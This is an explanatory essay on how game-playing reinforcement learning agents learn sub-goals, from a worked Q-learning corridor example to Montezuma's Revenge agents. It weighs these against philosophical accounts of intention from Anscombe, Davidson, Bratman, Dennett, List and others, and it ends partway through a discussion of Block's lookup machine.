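# Intention and Human-Likeness in Game-Playing AI: What Learned Sub-Goals and Behaviour Can Show

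## How a game-playing agent learns, and what counts as a sub-goal

Game-playing agents are computer programs that observe a game and choose moves. Researchers have written them since the 1950s, first for board games such as chess and later for video games. Many of the strongest learn by reinforcement, a kind of trial and error in which the program receives a number called the reward after each action, and training adjusts the program to collect more of it. Agents trained this way often act in ordered sequences. For example, an agent might fetch a key, carry it past several hazards and use it to open a door. People watching tend to say that it fetched the key in order to open the door. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether such a description is literally true, a useful shorthand or a mistake, and their disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what agents do and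 don't learn from training.

Even a very small game raises the question of what counts as a sub-goal. A corridor has four positions, numbered −1, 0, 1 and 2. The agent starts at 0, with a key at −1 and a locked door at 2. On each turn it steps left or right. It picks up the key by stepping onto −1, and if it reaches 2 with the key, the door opens, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the game. Picking up the key earns no reward, and neither does anything else. After enough training, the agent walks away from the door, collects the key, and then turns round.

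### From reward to a table of values

In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, Plaat (2020) describes such a game by its states, its actions, the probabilities of moving between states, its rewards and a discount factor. A state is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In the corridor, the state includes the agent's position and whether it holds the key, because the best step from position 0 is left without the key and right with it. An action is a step in either direction. Training changes the policy, which is the rule that maps states to actions.

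The discount reduces the value of later rewards. Here it is 0.9 per step, so a reward for the next action counts in full, a reward one step later counts nine-tenths, and each further step of delay multiplies it by 0.9 again. The direct route from the start is left, right, right, right. The reward of 10 arrives on the fourth action, after three steps of delay, so going left first has a value of 10 × 0.9³, or 7.29. An agent that goes right first has to come back for the key and gets the 10 on the sixth action at the earliest, so going right first has a value of 10 × 0.9⁵, or 5.90. Without a discount, both first steps would have a value of 10, because an agent that wastes two moves still reaches the door.

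The agent does not start out with these numbers. Q-learning, one of the standard methods, builds them from experience. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s, and after each action it applies the rule

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, γ is the discount, and α is the learning rate, which controls how far the estimate moves. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Each update moves the estimate towards the latest reward plus the discounted value of the best next action.

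Suppose every estimate starts at zero, α is 1 so that each update replaces the old estimate completely, and the agent wanders aimlessly until it opens the door. This first run changes only the estimate for stepping right from position 1 with the key, which becomes 10. The earlier steps stay at zero because they led to states whose estimates were still zero. If the next runs take the direct route, the estimate for the step into position 1 becomes 0.9 × 10, or 9, on the second run, and the estimate for the step off the key's square becomes 8.1 on the third. On the fourth run, the estimate for the step left from the start becomes 7.29, even though that step has never earned a reward itself.

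The agent also has to try actions that look inferior, or it would never find out about them. A common device is to act at random some fixed share of the time, say one step in ten. Once it has tried everything often enough, the table settles. (A step into the end wall leaves the agent where it is.)

| State | Step left | Step right |
|---|---|---|
| Position 0, no key | 7.29 | 5.90 |
| Position 1, no key | 6.56 | 5.31 |
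| Position −1, with key | 7.29 | 8.10 |
| Position 0, with key | 7.29 | 9.00 |
| Position 1, with key | 8.10 | 10.00 |

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, describes this as credit passing back through the actions that lead to a reward, and points out that an action that doesn't change the score can still be necessary for reaching the highest scores. An image classifier, by contrast, receives the correct answer for every picture, and its answers don't affect which picture comes next. Butlin's main example of reinforcement learning is DQN, a 2015 program that reached human level on Atari video games. It works on the same principle as the corridor agent, but uses a neural network instead of a table because a game has too many possible screens to list.

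In the finished table, the entry for stepping left from the start is a number. The table contains no plan and no record that this number came from a door.

### Three sources of sub-goals

A sub-goal is an intermediate state that an agent reaches because doing so helps it reach a later one. Holding the key is an example, but researchers use the word for quite different arrangements. A designer may write the sub-goal into the training, or one module of the agent may learn to set it for another. The agent may also have a single undivided policy, like the table above, and the sub-goal may be something an observer sees in its behaviour.

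Designers add sub-goals because an agent learning by trial and error must reach a reward by chance before it can learn from it. This is easy with only four squares, but KeyCorridor, a common test with several rooms, a key and a locked door, gives a reward only for completing the whole task. *Going Beyond State-Reaching* (2026) notes that random exploration there is unlikely ever to reach that reward. One remedy is to reward progress. In a similar grid, *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) gives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door and 1 for reaching the final target, plus small rewards for each step towards the next target.

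Such rewards can change what produces the behaviour without changing the behaviour itself. Suppose the corridor gave a one-time reward of 2 for fetching the key. Stepping left from the start would have the value 9.29, and the agent would take the same four steps as before. If the discount were then lowered to 0, so that only the next step's reward counted, the agent would still fetch the key. In the original corridor, both first steps would then have the value 0, so the values would not favour the step to the key.

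An observer's sub-goals can be as exact as a designer's. *Mind-Studio* (2026) divides the opening of Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game full of keys and doors, into eight milestones that must be reached in order, including climbing down to the key, obtaining it and unlocking the door. A short piece of code checks each one. For instance, the key counts as obtained when its image vanishes from the screen and the inventory goes up by one. The checks use only the state of the game, so an agent that uses a plain table of values could pass them as well as one that uses an elaborate planner.

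### Options

Researchers usually describe behaviour made up of parts using the options framework. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria et al., 2025) defines an option by three components: a starting condition, which sets the states where the option may begin; a policy, which selects actions while the option runs; and a stopping condition, which gives the probability of stopping in each state. A higher-level policy chooses among the options. In the simplest scheme, "call and return", the chosen option keeps control until it stops, and then the higher-level policy chooses again.

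The corridor could have an option for fetching the key. It can start wherever the agent lacks the key, its policy is to step left, and it stops once the agent has the key. A second option, for opening the door, can start wherever the agent has the key, steps right, and stops at the door. The agent now makes two decisions on the journey instead of four. The value of the journey is the same as before. The door option, starting from the key's square, earns the 10 on its third step, so its value is 8.1, and the one step needed to reach the key reduces this to 7.29. Learning is different because credit has to pass back across only one join between decisions instead of three.

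An option need not have a sub-goal. For example, "step left until a timer runs out" is an option with no goal. Klissarov and colleagues use the term "subgoal option" for an option that comes with an objective, usually a separate internal reward that the option's policy learns to collect. They also note that single-step actions are always enough to express an optimal policy, and that a badly chosen set of options can rule out the best behaviour. Dividing an agent into levels mainly speeds up learning, so an orderly sequence of actions is not evidence that the agent has levels.

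### A manager and a worker

Somebody still has to choose the options, unless the agent can learn its own. The manager-worker design is one way to do that. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, split the agent into two networks, which they call the Manager and the Worker. With some detail from the survey *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the process runs as follows:

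1. The Manager converts the state of the game into a point in a space of features that it has learned for itself.
2. At a slower pace than the game, it outputs a goal, which is a direction in that space.
3. The Worker selects an action at every step, with the goal as one of its inputs, and earns an internal reward for moving through the space in that direction.
4. The Manager learns only from the reward that the game gives. No training signal flows back to it from the Worker.

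In the corridor, a well-trained Manager would output one direction that corresponds to getting the key and, once the agent has it, another that corresponds to approaching the door. The sub-goal here is a definite quantity inside the agent, and it influences the Worker's actions. But it is an unlabelled list of numbers, so a researcher would have to work out what it stands for.

Some agents produce sub-goals that people can read. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery* (Demin and Ponomaryov, 2022) uses a grid where an agent can pick up a type 3 item only after picking up a type 2 item, and a type 2 item only after a type 1 item. The designers give the agent the final goal but no reward function. The agent uses its own history to derive rules about what each action does, chains these rules into policies, and then searches for intermediate states that make the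 policies for the final goal more reliable. For example, walking up to a type 3 item often achieves nothing but works once the agent has collected a type 2 item, so the agent adds a new condition, HasType2, and pursues it as a sub-goal.

### Montezuma's Revenge

Researchers have tried most of these arrangements on Montezuma's Revenge, which has long been a standard hard test. Lintunen and Machado (2026) explain in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* that to finish the first level, a player must visit at least 15 of 24 rooms, collect three of the four keys and keep two of them unused until the third-to-last room. The first room resembles the corridor, with ladders, a rope and a deadly skull between the player and the key. However, in the set-up that *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, the agent receives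 100 points as soon as it gets the key, and 300 for the door. The ladders and the rope earn no points, so they are more like the key in the corridor, which gives no reward.

Early hierarchical agents for this room relied on sub-goals that people picked by hand. In 2016, Kulkarni and colleagues chose six: the two doors, three ladders and the key. Their agent reached a door after 2.5 million training samples. In 2018, Le and colleagues cut the list to four and added a human expert during training. They reported solving the room after 2.3 million steps.

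Penzkofer, Schaefer and colleagues (2024), in *Int-HRL*, took the sub-goals from human eye movements instead. They used recordings of one person's gaze and moves over 20 episodes of the game. For each episode they built a heat map of where the player had looked, kept the hottest areas, drew boxes the size of the game character around them and merged the boxes that overlapped. This left 11 candidate places in the first room. They kept the seven that the player had visited, in the order of the visits: the middle ladder, the rope, the bottom-right ladder, the area around the skull, the bottom-left ladder, the key and the left door. The full route has 12 stages because the player has to retrace most of the path after taking the key.

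As a check that gaze carries the right information, Penzkofer and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the player's next sub-goal from features such as how long and how recently the player had looked at each place. It was right 72.8% of the time, against 14.3% for guessing. They then trained a separate low-level agent for each of the 12 stages. The combined system reached the left door reliably, meaning in at least 90 of 100 trials, after 450,000 steps. (*Towards Intention-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2023), an earlier workshop version, gave 625,000.)

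The fivefold gain is less certain than it looks because Penzkofer and colleagues could not reproduce the 2.3 million figure that Le and colleagues published. The newer system also had seven distinct sub-goals, compared with four in the older one, so part of the improvement may come from having more sub-goals rather than from using gaze. The method is also hard to scale, since it uses 12 agents for one room and 23 rooms remain. But in two other Atari games, Venture and Hero, a single agent with gaze-derived sub-goals and a reward for getting closer to them solved the first room after 560,000 and 120,000 steps, respectively.

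The "intention" in the full title of *Int-HRL* is the human player's. The agent is given its sub-goals from outside, whether they come from a gaze recording or are picked by hand.

Lintunen and Machado object to giving an agent any sub-goals from outside, because doing so assumes what the agent ought to discover. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns features of the game that change slowly as it plays, such as which large region of the map it is in. For each feature, it trains two options, one rewarded internally for raising the feature's value and the other for lowering it. A main network learns from the game's score when to use an option and when to use a single action.

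If each state in the corridor includes both the agent's position and whether it has the key, the seven states form a line: positions 2, 1 and 0 without the key, then −1, where the agent picks it up, then 0, 1 and 2 with it. The slowest-changing feature rises steadily along this line. An agent following an option that rewards increases in this feature would walk to the key and then to the door, even though the reward isn't defined in terms of either.

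In the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, Wayfarer can reach the key by choosing a handful of options, whereas choosing single actions would take about 70 decisions. None of the options has the key as its target. Each has the same probability of stopping at every step, and the main network chains several into a route to the key. Lintunen and Machado also examined which choices the main network favoured during one training run. It favoured options soon after the agent first entered a room and single actions once the room was familiar. They interpret this as the agent gradually turning what its options did into an ordinary step-by-step policy. If they are right, the agent can at first reach the key through a chain of options and later through a single policy that isn't divided into options, and someone watching the screen might see no difference.

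### With and without a model

Wayfarer and the corridor's Q-learner are both model-free agents. A model-free method, in Plaat's account, learns its values or its policy directly from experience. A model-based method computes with a model of how actions change the state, which may come from the rules of the game or be learned by the agent. Given the rules of the corridor, a model-based agent can follow the possible sequences of moves to their ends and calculate 7.29 before taking a step. The Q-learner has to walk the route several times and keeps only the resulting numbers, but it then takes the same four steps as the model-based agent.

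Scores in larger games do not separate model-free from model-based agents either. On ten Atari games that demand long exploration or careful credit assignment, Lintunen and Machado found that Wayfarer roughly matched DreamerV3, a model-based agent that learns partly from experience it generates with its own model. The two labels describe how engineers built an agent, not what its network computes after training. Lintunen and Machado suggest that learning from a store of replayed experience can itself count as planning, and other researchers have found signs of planning inside networks built without a model.

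## What an intention is, and how it differs from a goal

People who say that the corridor agent fetched the key in order to open the door are crediting it with an intention. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), the starting point for much later philosophy of action, distinguishes three uses of the word. A person playing Montezuma's Revenge may press a button intentionally, press it with the further intention of reaching the key, and intend to finish the level tomorrow. The claim about the corridor agent concerns a further intention, meaning an outcome that the agent acts to bring about.

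These uses don't always apply together. Someone who presses buttons idly does so intentionally, but for no further end. Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, describes a person who intends to build a squirrel house but may never do anything towards it.

Intending something is also more than wanting it. Bratman (1984) points out in *Two Faces of Intention* that a person can reasonably want to play basketball and to finish a paper today, knowing that there is time for only one, but it would be irrational to intend to do both.

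Intention also differs from biological function. A heart's function is to pump blood, but the heart intends nothing. An animal can intend things that do it no good, like the dog in Richter's *See, Its Eye is Fixed on It* (2020) that tries to eat chocolate, which can poison it. Intention is also distinct from intentionality, which is the property of being about something. A belief that the door is locked is about the door, but holding that belief isn't intending anything.

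"Goal" is a looser word than any of these. It can mean the square where a game ends, a target a designer writes into the training, or the numbers a Manager network sends to a Worker. An agent can have a goal in all three senses, and it may still be unclear whether it intends anything.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

Anscombe defines an intentional action as one to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense where a positive answer gives a reason for acting, such as "To open the door". The question doesn't apply if the person replies "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary, like the jerk people sometimes give as they fall asleep. It still applies if the person replies "For no particular reason", because they accept the question but have no reason to give. O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, calls the approach strikingly social.

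The same action can be intentional under one description and unintentional under another. In Anscombe's main example, a man moves his arm up and down, which works a pump, which fills a house's water supply, which poisons the people inside. If asked why he is moving his arm, he can say that he is pumping. If asked why he is pumping, he can say that he is filling the supply, and so on to the poisoning. Each answer gives an intention behind the action as previously described. In the corridor, stepping left, getting the key and opening the door form a similar order. Nobody has to think through the steps for this order to exist, so the corridor agent's lack of reasoning about the key does not by itself rule out intention.

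The man does need a special kind of knowledge. He can say what he is doing without looking, much as a person writing with closed eyes knows that they are writing. Anscombe illustrates this knowledge with a shopper's list, which she contrasts with the list a detective makes by following the shopper and writing down what he buys. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if the list and the basket don't match, the shopper corrects the basket and the detective corrects the list.

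During training, the corridor agent's table is more like the detective's list, because the learning rule changes an estimate when a reward differs from it. The manager-worker design is closer to the shopper's list, because the Worker has to change the state of the game to fit the Manager's goal.

The corridor agent can't answer questions, but neither can a cat, and Anscombe held that animals have intentions even though they can't express them. Richter discusses her example of a bird that lands on a twig to peck at some seed. Someone has smeared the twig with a sticky substance to trap birds. The bird intentionally landed on the twig, but it did not intentionally land in the trap. People supply both descriptions, and philosophers disagree about what makes one of them right. Gustafsson thinks it depends on what is good for birds of that kind. Richter replies that we can often simply see what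 an animal is trying to do, as with the dog and the chocolate, whether or not it is good for the animal.

If Richter is right, an agent might have intentions without being biological, though all his cases are people and animals. The corridor agent's four steps fit "fetching the key" and "going to the left-hand end" equally well. But if the key were at position 1 instead, the trained agent would still walk left from the start, because its table has no entry for where the key is. "Going to the left-hand end" is therefore the better description. "Fetching the key" would better describe an agent that had trained with the key in many places and went wherever the key was.

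Anscombe also holds that we can say someone does one thing in order to bring about another only if the person treats "but if you do that, it won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. If somebody changed the lock in the corridor so that the key no longer worked, the Q-learner would go on fetching the key until enough failed runs had lowered its estimates.

### Davidson: reasons as causes

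A person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. Davidson thought that only causation could explain the difference between having a reason and acting for it. In his 1963 account, someone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that this action is of that kind. Davidson calls this attitude and belief together the primary reason and holds that it causes the action. His example is a man who flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler, which Davidson counts as one action. Wanting the light on and believing that the switch would turn it on explains why the man flipped the switch, but not why he alerted the prowler.

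A well-known problem for the account is that an intention can cause exactly the right movement without the movement being intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) shows this with a conspirator who intends to shake as a signal to a confederate, and whose intention makes him so nervous that he shakes. Davidson therefore required the attitudes to cause the action "in the right way", but he gave up hope of saying what the right way was without using the idea of intention again.

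To apply the account to the corridor, we have to ask whether the agent contains something like a desire and something like a belief that together produce the step left. The table combines the two in a single number. The entry 7.29 depends on both the reward for opening the door and how to get there, and neither can be changed separately in the table. A model-based agent stores them separately. If a programmer edits its model so that the key no longer opens the door, the agent will stop fetching the key at its next calculation, even though the reward for an open door is unchanged. This is much closer to a primary reason, although a critic could still deny that having a reward setting amounts to wanting something.

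Even then, it can be unclear which reason an agent acts on. In the version of the corridor with a bonus for picking up the key, either the bonus or the door alone would make the agent step left, and the table stores only their combined value. There may be no fact about which of the two the agent went for.

Davidson revised his view because someone who only intends to build the squirrel house has not acted, so there is no action for a primary reason to cause. He came to treat intending as a separate state, an all-out judgement that the action is desirable. Bratman objected that people can choose between two options even when they know that neither is better.

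### Bratman: intentions as commitments

Bratman starts from intentions about the future, whereas Anscombe started from action. Bratman argues that people are planning creatures who settle some questions in advance to coordinate what they do over time and with each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, his 1987 book describes intentions as attitudes that control conduct, that people tend to keep without reconsidering, and that they use when reasoning about means. For example, a woman who decides on Monday to take Friday's train to Leeds stops weighing whether to go. She starts working out how to get to the station and turns down a dinner invitation in London for Friday evening.

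In one argument, Bratman uses a video game to argue that people can do something intentionally without intending to do it. A player tries to guide a missile into a target, doubts that it will work, and hits the target through skill. The player hits it intentionally. The player, who is ambidextrous, then plays two such games at once, one with each hand, knowing that the games are linked so that it is impossible to hit both targets. Trying for both is sensible because it raises the chance of hitting one. If the player hits the first target, that is intentional too. If hitting a target intentionally required intending to hit it, the player must have intended to hit the first target and, by symmetry, the second as well. The player knows that those intentions can't both succeed, so having both would be irrational. But the player isn't being irrational, so hitting a target intentionally must not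 require intending to hit it. The player must still intend something, but it may be only to try for each target.

This argument distinguishes fairly sharply between goals and intentions. On this argument, both targets are the player's goals in the ordinary sense, but the player intends to hit neither. Critics such as Hugh McCann object that it posits too many states that resemble intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one alternative, in which the player does intend to hit both targets and the demand for consistency can give way when there is good reason.

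The corridor agent does poorly by Bratman's marks of intention. It consults its table afresh at every step and carries nothing forward except its position and whether it has the key. It keeps going towards the key only because each step that way has the highest value in the table, not because it is sticking to an earlier decision. An agent with call-and-return options does somewhat better, because it doesn't drop an option partway when another becomes more attractive. But the option for fetching the key doesn't start any reasoning about how to fetch it. To have an intention in Bratman's sense, an agent would need a state that survives small changes in what looks best, starts a search for means, and keeps the agent from adopting conflicting plans.

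### The objection from reinforcement learning

On Bratman's account, an intention ends deliberation about what to do, and planning how to do it follows. *Plans, Planning, and Intention*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses reinforcement learning to argue against this order. It defines planning as simulating the outcomes of future decisions with a model of the environment, which is how a model-based agent makes its choices. Planning is then the same process as deliberation, so an intention can't come between them. The agent also selects means and ends together, because the value of an end depends on the actions that lead to it and on how likely they are to work.

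The evidence comes from two-stage tasks, where the first choice affects which options are likely to be available at the second stage. When experimenters change those probabilities or the second-stage rewards, people's first choices change too. This suggests that people consider how they would reach a goal while they are choosing it.

Bratman could reply that plans are usually partial. The woman who decides on Friday's train has probably checked that the trip is possible, and his view allows her to simulate it. His view requires only that her decision settle one question and leave others for later, such as how to get to the station, which she then answers on the assumption that she is going. The two-stage tasks measure how people make a first choice, not whether they stick to it when the alternatives become slightly better. On this reply, an agent that reran its whole simulation before every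 step would plan without forming intentions, but it would not show that people do the same.

The objection is stronger against the idea of a clean switch from thinking about ends to thinking about means, since the two-stage results suggest that people do both at once. It barely applies to the corridor's Q-learner, which doesn't simulate anything and so doesn't plan by the abstract's definition.

### Software that stores its intentions

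Some programmers have implemented Bratman's account of intention in software. A belief-desire-intention program keeps separate records of its beliefs, the outcomes it desires, and the plans it is committed to. Its intentions must be consistent with one another, even if its desires conflict. In the corridor, such a program could hold the belief that the key is at −1 and the desire that the door be open. It would then add "open the door" to its list of intentions, with a plan to get the key first, and keep that entry until the door was open or the plan proved unworkable. A researcher could read the intention from the list.

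Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, describes an early formal account of intention by Cohen and Levesque. In their 1990 logic, an agent that intends to reach a state must have the goal of bringing it about by its own actions and at least an initial plan for doing so. A further clause excludes cases where the agent reaches the state by accident. Ashton also suggests that Bratman's theories and the symbolic AI of the 1980s influenced each other, which may explain why they fit together so well.

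A stored entry labelled "intention" is little evidence that a program has intentions. If the program discarded its list and chose again at every step, the entry would not be a commitment of the kind Bratman describes. A trained network could also contain something that functions like the list, even if nobody had labelled it.

### Direct and oblique intent

Ashton bases a definition of intention for algorithms on how criminal courts decide what people intended. A person directly intends a result if it is the aim of their action, even if it is unlikely, as when an assassin takes a shot from very far away. They also directly intend the means necessary to achieve that aim. In a 1960 English case, a defendant who had bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption had still intended to corrupt a public official.

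Oblique intent covers side effects. In the standard example, someone puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance, knowing that the passengers will almost certainly die if it explodes. Their deaths are neither the aim nor a means to it. Under R v Woollin, the leading English case, a jury may not find that a defendant intended to kill or seriously injure unless it is sure that death or serious injury was a virtually certain result of the defendant's actions and that the defendant realised this.

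Philosophers don't all treat side effects this way. Suppose the man at the pump knows the water is poisoned but says he was only doing his job. For Anscombe, that answer doesn't give a reason for the poisoning, so it isn't one of the answers that define intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes him as poisoning the household intentionally without intending to. Under the Woollin rule, a jury could find that he intended to kill if he realised deaths were virtually certain.

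Ashton lists twelve requirements for a definition of intent that could apply to an algorithm. Nearly all come from law, and Ashton credits only two to Bratman. The other philosophical matches in the table are resemblances.

| Requirement | What it demands | Source or nearest account |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The agent is, or could be, aware of what it intends | Anscombe: "I did not know I was doing that" |
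| Freedom of choice | The agent could have acted differently | Law; Anscombe excludes involuntary movements |
| Performance | The agent acts, and doesn't merely wish or plan | Bratman, credited by Ashton |
| Causal link | The agent's action brings about the result | Law |
| Knowledge of the effect | The agent foresees the result | Davidson: the belief in a primary reason |
| Foreseeable, not likely | A long shot still counts | Law; Bratman's player doubts success |
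| Means-end consistency | Necessary steps to an intended result are intended | Bratman, credited by Ashton |
| Side effects | Almost certain side effects are obliquely intended | Law |
| Commitment | Intending a future result requires commitment to act | Bratman |
| Subjective judgement | The agent's own estimates count, even if wrong | Law; for Davidson, a false belief can supply a reason |
| Temporal consistency | The intention exists at the time of the act | Law |
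| Independence from success | A failed attempt can be intended | Law; Bratman agrees |

Ashton's credit to Bratman for "performance" is odd. Ashton says that someone who plans to buy a lottery ticket doesn't intend to win until they buy it. But in *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman treats intentions that nobody has yet acted on as the basic case.

A more serious problem is that Ashton's definition of direct intent does not separate it from oblique intent. Under this definition, an agent directly intends a result if it had a choice, could observe or infer the result, foresaw that the action could cause it, and aimed at it. But an agent can count as aiming at a result merely because it had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause that result. The bomber could have left the bomb at home, which would have made the passengers' deaths less likely, so by this definition the bomber directly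 intended them.

Whether the corridor agent meets the definition depends mostly on foresight. Ashton requires an agent to be able to predict the results of its actions with its own causal model, and notes that model-free agents may not explicitly predict any result. Ashton also says these agents plan implicitly, because expected rewards carry information back from later states. The route to the door may therefore count as a plan, but the table estimates future reward and contains no prediction that stepping left will lead to a key.

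The gap is clearest for side effects. Suppose stepping onto the key's square also sets off an alarm, which makes no difference to the reward. After training, the table would contain the same numbers with or without the alarm, so nothing in it could amount to the agent realising that the alarm was virtually certain. A model-based agent whose model included the alarm could meet that condition. For a trained network, a researcher would have to test whether anything inside it predicts the key, the door or the alarm, and whether changing that prediction changes what the agent does.

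## Reading intention from behaviour

Most people who watch a game-playing agent never see the table or network that chooses its moves. They see the agent fetch a key and open a door, and they conclude that it fetched the key in order to open the door. Written out in full, their reasoning is:

1. The agent's behaviour is an ordered sequence that ends in a result.
2. Supposing that the agent has this result as its goal predicts the behaviour better than rival descriptions do.
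3. Anything that we can best predict in this way has the goal.
4. So the agent has the goal.

The fact that the behaviour is an ordered sequence establishes very little, because every sequence ends in something and the observer chooses where to cut it. An agent that tossed a coin before each step in the corridor would still go left once and then right three times in one run out of 16, and anyone who saw only that run would see what looks like a perfect errand. An observer who watched more runs would soon detect luck but not habit, because an agent with a fixed routine of one step left and three steps right would repeat the errand every time. The argument therefore depends on whether attributing a goal to the agent predicts its behaviour better than luck, habit or mechanism does, and on whether predicting well is enough for the agent to count as having a goal.

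### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, gave the best-known argument that a thing has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it reliably predicts its behaviour. He distinguishes three ways to make such predictions. In the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what the thing is made of. In the design stance, we assume that it works as its designer intended, which is how we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then expect it to do what best serves those wants in light of those beliefs.

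A typical chess position allows many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen are worth considering. An opponent who knows nothing about the program can rule out the rest by asking what a rational player would do. For example, a rational player wouldn't take a knight if that meant losing a rook. This method often doesn't identify the exact move the program will make.

Dennett holds that a system has beliefs and desires in the full sense if we can predict it reliably and in great variety from the intentional stance. He does not treat this success as evidence of some further fact. He would therefore accept the premise that anything best predicted by supposing a goal has that goal.

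One objection is that anything could then count as a rational agent. Even a lectern could be said to believe it is at the centre of the civilised world and to want to stay there, since it does stay there. Dennett replies that the intentional stance gives no new predictive power in this case, because we already knew that the lectern would do nothing and made up beliefs and desires to match.

The same reply counts against some claims about the corridor agent. Someone who watches the four steps and then says the agent wanted the door open has only fitted a goal to known facts. The goal has to predict something new, such as what the agent would do if it started at position 1 without the key. The goal of opening the door correctly predicts that the agent would go left from there too, but so does the goal "go to the left-hand end, then to the right-hand end".

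Another objection is that beliefs and goals would exist only for observers who need them to predict behaviour. Dennett imagines Martians who know physics so well that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords without needing the idea that the broker wants to buy 500 shares of General Motors. He thinks they would still be missing something real, because countless different movements could have placed the same order with the same effect on the market. An agent that reached the key by many different routes, recovering whenever something blocked its way, would show a similar pattern, which would not be visible in a record of its button presses.

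### The queen that came out early

Dennett's most quoted example from games comes from his review of a book by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* recounts, the designer of a chess program told Dennett that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. Yet nothing stored in the program meant "I should get my queen out early", and the tendency emerged from other computations.

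The example was aimed at Fodor's theory that thinking consists of operations on sentence-like mental representations. Fodor's defenders usually reply by distinguishing a program's data from its rules. The program has to store the data it works on, such as the positions of the pieces, but it can follow a rule without storing a statement of it. Every computer must follow some rules in this way, and getting the queen out early could be one of them.

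This reply may rescue Fodor's theory, but it doesn't settle whether bringing the queen out early was the program's goal. Suppose the program rated positions by counting the squares its pieces attacked. The queen attacks more squares than any other piece, so the program would tend to bring it out early. But if it could attack just as many squares with its bishops and rooks, it might leave the queen on its starting square. The designer's prediction would be right in most games, yet bringing the queen out early would be at most a means of attacking more squares. So a description can predict an agent's behaviour well and still be wrong about its goal.

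### Evidence for agency

For Dennett, part of what it is to have beliefs and goals is that attributing them to a system successfully predicts its behaviour. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, finds this too dependent on the interpreter and treats the success as evidence instead. Physicists have good reason to think that gravity exists because assuming it explains a great deal. In the same way, if we can explain a system well only by treating it as an agent, that is evidence that it is one. List compares this evidence to a driving licence, which indicates that someone can drive but isn't what their ability consists of.

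On this view, the argument from prediction gives a probable conclusion that later evidence could overturn. List also answers critics who say that a program only carries out calculations. A human being can be described at one level as a mass of cells and at another as someone who votes and keeps promises, and the truth of the lower-level description doesn't make the higher-level one false.

Physicists accept gravity because it explains what rival ideas can't. List likewise says that we shouldn't treat a system as making choices unless doing so explains its behaviour clearly better than the alternatives. He doesn't count a simple chess computer, because we could describe it without mentioning choice, as a fixed function from each board position to the next. Here he disagrees with Dennett, who uses chess computers as a standard case.

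List concedes in a footnote that if we can specify that function only by mentioning the objective the program maximises, we may not have removed the idea of choice after all. This matters a good deal in chess, where nobody could write out the function position by position. The corridor agent's function is easy to write out, because the rule "go left until you have the key, then go right" covers every state. By List's test, then, there is little reason to call the corridor agent a chooser, and more reason to call a strong chess program one.

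For very complex AI systems, List suggests that non-agential explanations may be practically impossible, and that ascribing agency could then be as justified as it is for people. But complexity alone isn't enough. The weather is too complex to follow molecule by molecule, and supposing that a storm wants something doesn't help anyone forecast it. Ascribing a goal to a system also has to help predict its behaviour where a lower-level description is impractical.

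### The thermostat

Dennett's critics often bring up the thermostat. It turns off the boiler when the room is warm enough, so we could say that it wants the room at a certain temperature and believes the room has reached it. Dennett accepts this, partly as a joke, but adds that a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to different equipment.

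He then imagines improving the device. It gets an eye to recognise shivering people, an ear to hear complaints, and enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December. It also buys its own fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the device could do without internal changes, until it becomes hard to say that its states are about anything except heating this room.

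By this standard, the corridor agent is close to the plain thermostat. Nothing in its table of numbers is specific to keys and doors, so the table would work equally well for a boat that had to collect a pilot upstream before heading down to the harbour. A network that had learned to find keys in thousands of different game screens would be much harder to reuse for another task.

Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a different way to separate animals from thermostats. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to many sights and smells. Its physiology is unlikely to show what these activities have in common, but saying that it wants food does. A thermostat always does the same thing by the same mechanism, so a wiring diagram unifies its behaviour just as well as a desire would.

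Bennett's condition is useful for games because it depends on the variety of behaviour that the supposed goal brings together, not on how complicated the agent is. An agent that always takes the same path to the same key hardly meets the condition, even if a network with millions of connections controls it.

### Block's lookup machine

Variety of behaviour may not be enough either. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes a machine that can hold a sensible conversation for an hour on any subject. Its programmers have listed every conversation that two people could type in that time and kept those in which one side's replies make sense. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one at random and types the next line. It repeats this search after every remark.

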